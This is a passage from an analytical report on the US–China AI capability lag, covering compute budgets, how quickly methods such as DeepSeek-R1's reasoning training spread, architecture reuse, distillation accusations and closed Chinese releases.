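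The other error affects the result more. To check that their result didn't depend on guesses about closed models, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without those models, which made DeepSeek-V3 the best model in the last period. They put its compute at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 18 times Epoch's figure. They seem to have counted all of V3's parameters instead of only the active ones. With Epoch's figure, compute's contribution falls from 1.5 to 0.5. The two models' scores imply a total rise of 1.8 (the paper's table lists 2.5, which is the rise for GPT-4.5), so compute would explain about a quarter of it. This correction leaves β unchanged, although correcting every model of V3's type might change it.

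Leaving out reasoning models also makes compute look more important. The researchers note that frontier progress depends less on scale when they include the ten reasoning models in their data, though scale remains the largest factor. Epoch's scores suggest an even smaller role for scale. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 with about three times the training compute, an increase that should have added only 4 or 5 points. The 80–90% figure is therefore a poor guide to progress since late 2024, when reasoning models arrived.

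### Bigger models within China

Kimi K3 had the smallest lag of any Chinese model in 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion, which suggests that scale narrowed the gap, although Moonshot credits changes in architecture. K3's training compute is unknown because Moonshot does not appear to have published how much text it trained the model on.

DeepSeek offers a better comparison because it trained two sizes of V4 at the same time, with similar methods. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the numbers needed to estimate compute. V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters and learned from 33 trillion tokens, which makes about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V4 Flash has 13 billion and learned from 32 trillion, or 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. These are their scores at maximum reasoning effort:

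| Benchmark | What it tests | V4 Flash | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning | 86.2 | 87.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 88.1 | 90.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Fixing software | 52.6 | 55.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Long tasks on a command line | 56.9 | 67.9 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | Recall of facts | 34.1 | 57.9 |

Almost four times as much compute made little difference on three of these tests but a large difference on long tasks and factual recall. A shortage of training compute should therefore hurt Chinese models most on those two skills, and they have tended to trail furthest on long tasks.

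On the ECI, the benefit of size nearly disappears. The August 2026 updates of Flash and Pro scored 154.4 and 155.2, though a fourfold difference in compute should have produced a gap of about 5 points. Flash scored within 3 points of Kimi K3 with about a tenth of the parameters. Size probably contributed to K3's score, but other Chinese developers came close to that score the same summer with much smaller models.

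V4 Pro also matched GPT-5's ECI score eight and a half months later, using about a seventh of GPT-5's estimated training compute. At that pace, the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall about 15-fold a year, close to the median of 16-fold in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's study of catch-up progress. DeepSeek reached GPT-5's level mainly because it needed less compute than OpenAI had used.

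### What Chinese developers say about chips

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was export bans on advanced chips, not money. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of compute to research, whereas his team used most of its compute to serve customers. He estimated a 20% or lower chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American laboratories within three to five years.

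Both men had reasons to stress the shortage. They could use it to excuse a lag and to support a request for a larger budget or an import licence. But Beijing wants to show that China can do without American chips, so admitting a dependence on them carries some political risk.

DeepSeek's statements about compute for V4 concern serving the model more than training it. DeepSeek said that V4 Pro could cost up to 12 times as much as Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. It expected throughput to remain a problem until Huawei shipped large numbers of its Ascend 950PR systems in the second half of 2026, the South China Morning Post reported. In the technical report, DeepSeek lists as limitations of the model a complicated architecture and unstable training that it does not fully understand,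 but not chips. It puts V4 Pro three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning.

The price is better evidence than the explanation, because a high price loses customers. Pro costs twelve times as much as Flash, but it uses only 3.8 times as many active parameters per token and has 5.6 times as many parameters to hold in memory. The price gap is larger than either ratio would suggest, which is consistent with the company being unable to serve everyone who wanted Pro.

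Fortune (2026) argues that scarce compute has helped Chinese laboratories, and quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who said that researchers short of compute "also come up with extremely smart algorithms". Huang's company loses sales to export controls, so he benefits if people believe the controls backfire. DeepSeek's V4 Pro does show the kind of saving he means. When processing a million tokens, it needs 27% of the arithmetic per token that DeepSeek's previous model needed, and 10% of the memory for text it has already read. But DeepSeek published the method, so American laboratories can adopt it and run it on far more chips.

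### Experiments and customers

Final training runs take up a small part of a laboratory's compute, which may be why they predict scores so badly. The best evidence comes from the stock-market listings of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose what they spent on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the cost of each company's released models from their training compute, typical chip speeds and rental prices. They compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI:

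| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 to Sep 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |

The last column covers experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. OpenAI spent about 24 times as much as Z.ai on this work, compared with 18 times as much on final training runs.

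The size of a model's final training run can be a misleading measure of its developer's total compute. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Reasoning training was new, and learning to do it well took many experiments. A Chinese laboratory could have afforded a final run of GPT-5's size long before it could have afforded the experiments that led to it.

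A follower that learns from the leader may not need to do the whole search, so it could put more of its budget into final runs. MiniMax's higher share fits this account, but Z.ai's share does not. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, and MiniMax's share drops to 12.2% without the final runs of its video models.

Labs need the same chips to serve customers and to run experiments. In 2024 OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on serving users, in addition to $5 billion on R&D, according to Epoch AI. A lab with a popular model and a twentieth of OpenAI's budget has to either turn users away or slow its research. Serving a model on weaker chips also takes more engineering. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes engineering to serve V4 Pro on Nvidia's H20, which is still widely used but lacks the hardware for 4-bit arithmetic that newer chips have.

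If R&D compute is what counts, the lag is surprisingly short. OpenAI's R&D compute budget was about 23 times Z.ai's. Assuming Z.ai learns new methods without delay, the lag formula predicts a lag of 14 months if methods improve threefold a year, just under ten months if tenfold, and between six and seven if 60-fold. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 were 4.6 and 6.9 months behind when they came out in 2026. The true compute ratio may be somewhat smaller, because Z.ai's figure leaves out chips it owns, and the ratio may have changed since. Still, unless the fastest estimate of progress is right, Z.ai's compute must be about two to five times as effective as the formula assumes. Skipped experiments or capability borrowed from American models could explain the difference, but undisclosed American methods can't, because they would lengthen the predicted lag.

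## Checking how fast methods reach Chinese laboratories

The secrets-bound and rapid-diffusion explanations disagree about the delay d, the time between the leader having a method and the follower using it. Outsiders rarely know when a laboratory discovered a method, so in practice they can measure the time from the first public demonstration of a capability to the first Chinese model that equals it. This measure can overstate d, because the follower also needs time to train and release a model, or understate it, because the leader may have used the method for months before showing the result.

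| American model | What outsiders knew about the method | First rival American equal | First Chinese equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Almost nothing beyond its scores and answers | Claude 3 Opus, after 11.7 months | DeepSeek-V2, after 13.8 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to make the model reason at length | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, after 4.3 months | DeepSeek-R1, after 4.3 months |
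| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 (cyber skills) | Test results | GPT-5.5 came close after 16 days | None found by late November 2026 |

The first two rows use the scores and version dates in Epoch AI's US–China data and follow its rule of treating models within one point of each other as equal.

### GPT-4 was hard for everyone to match

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data, hardware and training method from its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), so American rivals knew almost as little about how the model was built as Chinese ones did. Anthropic needed nearly a year to match GPT-4. Meta needed sixteen months, although Epoch AI estimates that its Llama 3.1-405B used almost twice as much training compute as GPT-4. DeepSeek-V2 came out after Anthropic's model and before Meta's. On the stricter count, the first Chinese model to beat GPT-4 was Qwen2.5-72B, two months after Meta's. The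 Chinese lag of fourteen to eighteen months was therefore similar to that of Meta, which could buy any chip it wanted.

DeepSeek-V2 also used only about a twenty-first of GPT-4's compute. A developer limited to that much compute can't match GPT-4 until methods are 21 times as efficient. That would take 33 months if efficiency rises threefold a year, 16 months if it rises tenfold and 13 months if it rises 16-fold. The actual wait was 14 months, which fits the faster rates without any delay caused by secrecy. The comparison with GPT-4 therefore can't show whether secrecy or a shortage of compute caused the wait, because either would have produced a long one.

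### How DeepSeek reproduced o1's method

The second episode is more informative because the method was new and cheap to apply. OpenAI's announcement of o1-preview, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), explained that reinforcement learning had taught the model to work through a problem in writing before answering. It also showed that scores rose with more of this training and with more time to think. OpenAI did not explain how it rewarded the model, and it hid the full reasoning text, so rivals could not train on it.

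DeepSeek released R1 130 days after o1-preview, together with open weights and a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that explained the main steps. DeepSeek started from its existing V3 model, gave it problems with checkable answers and had it write a group of attempts at each one. A program then rewarded correct mathematics answers and code that passed its tests. The training algorithm, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others in its group:

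Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and Aᵢ determines how strongly training makes that attempt more or less likely. If one of four attempts is correct and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the correct one has an A of 1.73 and each wrong one has an A of −0.58. The model becomes more likely to reason as it did in the correct attempt, without anyone having to write out or grade the reasoning.

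DeepSeek first tried this without any worked examples. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 itself DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples and added further rounds of training. The paper also reported two approaches that failed, which saved other laboratories from repeating those experiments. DeepSeek did not publish its training data.

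DeepSeek seems to have developed R1 independently after OpenAI showed publicly that the approach worked and roughly what it involved. That information is valuable to a laboratory deciding how to use scarce chips. But DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, and R1-Zero improved by checking its own answers instead of copying someone else's reasoning. Mark Chen of OpenAI said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

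Lack of compute was not much of an obstacle either once DeepSeek knew what to do. In the version of the paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek reported that R1's reasoning training took about 147,000 H800 GPU-hours, only 5% of what it had reported for V3.

DeepSeek was not the only laboratory to move quickly:

| Laboratory | First reasoning model available to the public | Days after o1-preview |
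|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview, November 2024 | 69 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview, November 2024 | 77 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, December 2024 | 98 |
| xAI | Grok 3, February 2025 | 158 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 165 |
| Meta | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 573 |

The early previews were weaker than later models, and Anthropic may have chosen to wait until it had a better one. Still, two Chinese laboratories released reasoning models before any American rival of OpenAI did. Interconnects says the laboratory behind R1 changed direction faster than many American companies. If OpenAI's secret delayed Chinese laboratories, it delayed American ones at least as long.

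The strongest objection to the four-month estimate is that OpenAI had the idea well before September 2024. Reuters reported in November 2023 on an OpenAI project called Q*, which some staff considered a breakthrough in mathematical problem-solving. If Q* led to o1, the method stayed inside OpenAI for at least ten months before the public saw it, and DeepSeek's real delay was about fourteen months. A laboratory can keep a method secret for much longer if it doesn't release a product that reveals it.

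Learning the method was also not enough for DeepSeek to match the full o1, which OpenAI had released in December 2024. R1 scored higher than o1-preview on the ECI but 3 points below o1. No Chinese model clearly passed o1 until late July 2025, seven months after o1's release. China's lag fell to about one month when R1 came out and then rose back to seven, as it would if methods spread quickly but Chinese laboratories still had less compute. However, every strong Chinese release causes some drop and rebound, so the pattern alone is weak evidence.

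### No Chinese match yet for Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview made its largest gains on long tasks, particularly in cybersecurity. In the British AI Security Institute's first test, it finished a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had finished it. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a later version finished in six of ten attempts. The later version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no other model had done.

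Kimi K3 came out 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. K3 finished the company-network attack once in ten attempts. A model with a 30% success rate would do that badly or worse in about 15% of ten-attempt tests, so the number of completed attacks alone cannot distinguish K3 from the first version of Mythos Preview. The number of steps is more informative. K3 averaged 17 steps, close to Opus 4.6's 16 and well below Mythos Preview's 22. K3 had also done much worse than the leading American models on ExploitBench.

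A Chinese model may have matched Mythos Preview sooner at the narrower task of finding bugs. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2, released about ten weeks after Mythos Preview, equaled it in cybersecurity. Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance* reports that, with additional prompting, researchers got GLM-5.2 to match Mythos Preview at finding bugs. They got Claude Opus 4.8 to match it too, which suggests that finding bugs was not Mythos Preview's most distinctive strength. Finding a bug is only the first step in an attack, and GLM-5.2 did worse than K3 at exploiting bugs and moving through a network.

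No published test appears to show a Chinese model matching Mythos Preview across the full range of cyber skills. Barry estimated that GLM-5.3 matched closed models from six to seven months earlier, before Mythos Preview. By late November 2026, the wait for a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview had passed seven months, much longer than the wait for R1. A later Chinese model could have reached that level without anyone publishing a comparable test, because evaluators have tested few of them.

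Mythos Preview was harder for rivals to copy than o1-preview. Anthropic restricted access, so rivals could not study its answers until Fable 5 came out in June. Anthropic also gave no public explanation like OpenAI's, which had pointed to a particular kind of training. If the American lead comes from secrets, rivals should take a long time to match Mythos Preview under these conditions.

But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after the Mythos announcement, and the AI Security Institute found that both models had far exceeded its trend for cyber capability. OpenAI cannot have learned Anthropic's method and trained a model with it in that time, so the two companies must have been working on similar gains at the same time. They may have found the same methods separately or shared knowledge informally. The simplest explanation is that the gains came from familiar methods at a scale that few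 laboratories can afford.

### What Chinese developers publish and reuse

Methods also spread through papers and weights, and Chinese developers have used each other's work heavily. Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes an architecture similar to DeepSeek-V3's. Both models use multi-head latent attention, which compresses the model's memory of text it has already read. Moonshot used 384 experts (separate parts of the network) instead of 256, and half as many attention heads. K2 came out six and a half months after V3.

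Z.ai similarly adopted DeepSeek Sparse Attention for GLM-5 in February 2026, four and a half months after DeepSeek released its first model with the method. Sparse attention saves computation by letting the model look back at only a selection of earlier text. Labs that reuse each other's methods can run fewer experiments, which partly makes up for having fewer chips.

The attention method in Kimi K3 took a longer route, which crossed borders. The method, Kimi Delta Attention, keeps a fixed-size memory of earlier text instead of comparing each new word with every previous one. Interconnects traces the idea to Gated Delta Networks, which researchers introduced in late 2024, building on an earlier design called Mamba. Alibaba's Qwen models and Nvidia's Nemotron models have since adopted related designs. The idea was public for about a year and a half before it appeared in K3, and Moonshot had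 tried it in a smaller model in 2025. The delay came from testing and scaling up a published method.

Published methods account for only part of K3's improvement. Moonshot estimates that K3 gets 2.5 times as much from its training compute as K2 did. One published change, Attention Residuals, lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers. In Moonshot's experiments, this matched the ordinary design with 20% less compute, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. If that result holds at K3's size, it is a 1.25-fold gain, or about a quarter of the total on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from Kimi Delta Attention, from a network with more but smaller active parts, and from better training and data recipes. At launch, Moonshot had disclosed neither its training data nor its training methods.

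Other open-weight developers disclose just as little about their data. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla's 2026 review of 16 notable open releases found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Anyone can copy the architecture of a leading Chinese model within months, but they must work out for themselves how to choose and prepare the data. If data matters as much as Epoch AI suspects, the speed at which architectures are copied overstates how fast methods spread as a whole.

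Western developers build on Chinese weights too. Perplexity released a modified R1 within a month of the original, and Microsoft released its own in April 2025. In March 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, had open weights, and Chinese developers had made seven of those eight, according to Mozilla data reported by Tom's Hardware.

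These companies received the results of Moonshot's or DeepSeek's training without having to learn how to repeat it, so this kind of reuse spreads capability faster than knowledge. Publishing research is also unlikely to put China ahead, because American laboratories can use the same papers while publishing much less themselves.

### Rapid changes of leader in the United States

American laboratories are a useful comparison because export controls do not limit their access to chips. Epoch AI counts 17 changes in the leading model from February 2024 to June 2026, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. A rough reconstruction from Epoch's scores also gives 17 changes, starting with Claude 3 Opus and ending with Claude Fable 5. In 12 of them, the lead passed to a different company. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all led at some point.

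Seven weeks is too short for a rival to see a new model, work out its method, and train and release a better one, so most challengers must have been in development before the model they overtook came out. The fast turnover is therefore weak evidence of how quickly secrets leak. It does show that a single company's secrets have seldom been valuable enough to keep it ahead of a rival's next release.

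Some of the changes in the lead may not be real. In the data behind Epoch AI's 2026 comparison, Grok 4 beat o3 by 0.2 points and GPT-5.2 Pro beat Gemini 3 Pro by 0.7, far less than the margins of error. The median time before another company took the lead was about ten weeks. OpenAI's reasoning method gave it by far the longest lead, which lasted just over six months, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025.

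No Chinese laboratory has led this index, even though the lead has often passed from one American laboratory to another. A secret held by one company cannot explain that, so American laboratories as a group must have an advantage that Chinese ones lack. It could be compute or knowledge that circulates mainly among American companies.

Staff moves are one way such knowledge could circulate. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, and California courts generally don't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A researcher who knows which expensive experiments failed can save a new employer months of work, even without taking any documents.

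Meta offers the best test of what new staff can do. In April 2025 its Llama 4 Maverick was nearly seven months behind the American frontier on the ECI. That summer Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for a new laboratory. The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and was about two months behind. Meta had plenty of chips before the hiring, so the improvement suggests that a lack of know-how was holding it back. But Meta also reorganised its AI work and gave frontier models a higher priority, so the new staff may not explain all of the improvement.

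Chinese companies have also hired from American laboratories. ByteDance recruited Wu Yonghui from Google, and Tencent recruited Yao Shunyu from OpenAI. Neither company has held the Chinese record on the ECI, but Epoch has not scored every Chinese model. Two hires are also too few to show whether such moves shorten the lag. If knowledge spreads mainly through people changing jobs, immigration rules and working conditions could matter as much as guarding files.

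### Distillation and missing skills

Distillation can shorten the lag without transferring any methods, so it can make methods seem to spread faster than they do. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, roughly 13 million of them by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress but give no specific answer to Anthropic's figures. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, later accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable's best answers, according to The Decoder. Fable 5 had been public for only 37 days when Moonshot announced K3, so its answers could have affected only the last stages of training. In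 Interconnects' view, distillation played at most a small part in K3. A better test began in October 2026, when Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation. If Chinese models relied on Claude's answers, their post-training should now improve more slowly, while the methods they have already learned should remain useful.

Chinese models are weak on held-out tests and long tasks, which is the other reason to doubt that methods have fully spread to Chinese laboratories. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers may concentrate more on raising their public scores. If so, the weakness on private tests reflects priorities as well as ability. A shortage of know-how could also cause the weakness, for example if Chinese laboratories don't know how to build good practice tasks for agents. So could a shortage of compute, because the model has to generate a lot of text in each attempt at a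 long task that it learns from.

DeepSeek's larger V4 model does better than the smaller one on long command-line tasks, which favours the compute explanation. Spending on data could also explain the lag, without any difference in chips or secrets. Interconnects describes a Chinese data industry that is growing but still far below the scale of Anthropic's billion-dollar budgets. A Chinese laboratory could know which kinds of practice tasks it needs but be unable to pay for enough of them.

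The weakness on long tasks may also be shrinking. Mozilla fitted trend lines to METR's time horizons and found that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, close to Epoch's four-month average for general capability. It also estimated that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models, as Tom's Hardware reports. At those rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That forecast deserves little confidence because METR has published hardly any results for the leading Chinese models of 2026. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its technology chief called the report partly advocacy. K3's result on the simulated company network is firmer evidence. It did about as well there as a model released 5.3 months earlier, so it was only about a month further behind on a long attack than on the ECI.

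Evaluators could test models from Meta and xAI, which trail the leading American companies but have plenty of chips, to see whether know-how or compute explains why Chinese models are weak on long tasks. If Meta's and xAI's models are as weak on these tasks as Chinese models with the same general score, know-how or data is the more likely cause. If they do much better, the more likely cause is compute. The models compared need to be of similar age and general ability, since almost any newer model would do better on long tasks.

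### What closed Chinese releases could show

Alibaba has alternated between open and closed releases. It sold Qwen3.6 Plus and Qwen3.7-Max only as services. In July 2026, days after K3 appeared, it promised to publish the weights of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8. Interconnects saw this as a change of direction and noted that President Xi Jinping had committed China to open-source AI in a speech the same week. By late November, Alibaba had released the larger Qwen 4 as a closed model, according to Tom's Hardware.

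These releases create a possible test of how methods spread within China. If Chinese laboratories depend on each other's recipes, more secrecy should slow them down and lengthen the national lag. The effect would take time to appear, since in the earlier examples reused methods took four to seven months to reach a new model. Differences between the laboratories should also grow, as each would have to find improvements alone. If the lag hardly changes over a year or more, either reuse was not important or the remaining open developers are publishing enough to sustain it.

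So far there is no sign that closed Chinese models are better than open ones. At release, the closed model Qwen3.7-Max was slightly further behind the American frontier than the open models GLM-5.1 and Kimi K3 were. Chinese laboratories do not seem to have been hiding much stronger models behind paid services, though private systems that outsiders cannot test might be different.

A longer lag in 2027 would be hard to interpret, because the new limits on rented computing power and the stronger defences against distillation began at about the same time. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Z.ai has delayed releases because it lost access to advanced chips. Any of these constraints could slow Chinese progress even if no developer withheld its weights.

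Comparing Chinese laboratories with each other would remove some of this confusion, because the new American rules affect all of them. An analyst could track how quickly methods from DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open models reach Alibaba, and how quickly Alibaba's improvements reach the others. If Alibaba's rivals fell behind only on skills that Qwen 4 had improved, secrecy would be a plausible cause. If every laboratory fell behind together, the loss of compute or distillation would be a more likely cause.

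The analyst would also have to separate the lag of Chinese models from the lag of open-weight models. If China's best model is closed, its release can widen the measured gap between open and closed models even if no Chinese laboratory has slowed down. A closed Chinese model is also harder to evaluate, because CAISI would have to send its held-out tasks to the developer's service. With fewer independent tests, a change of one or two months in the lag would be even harder to detect.
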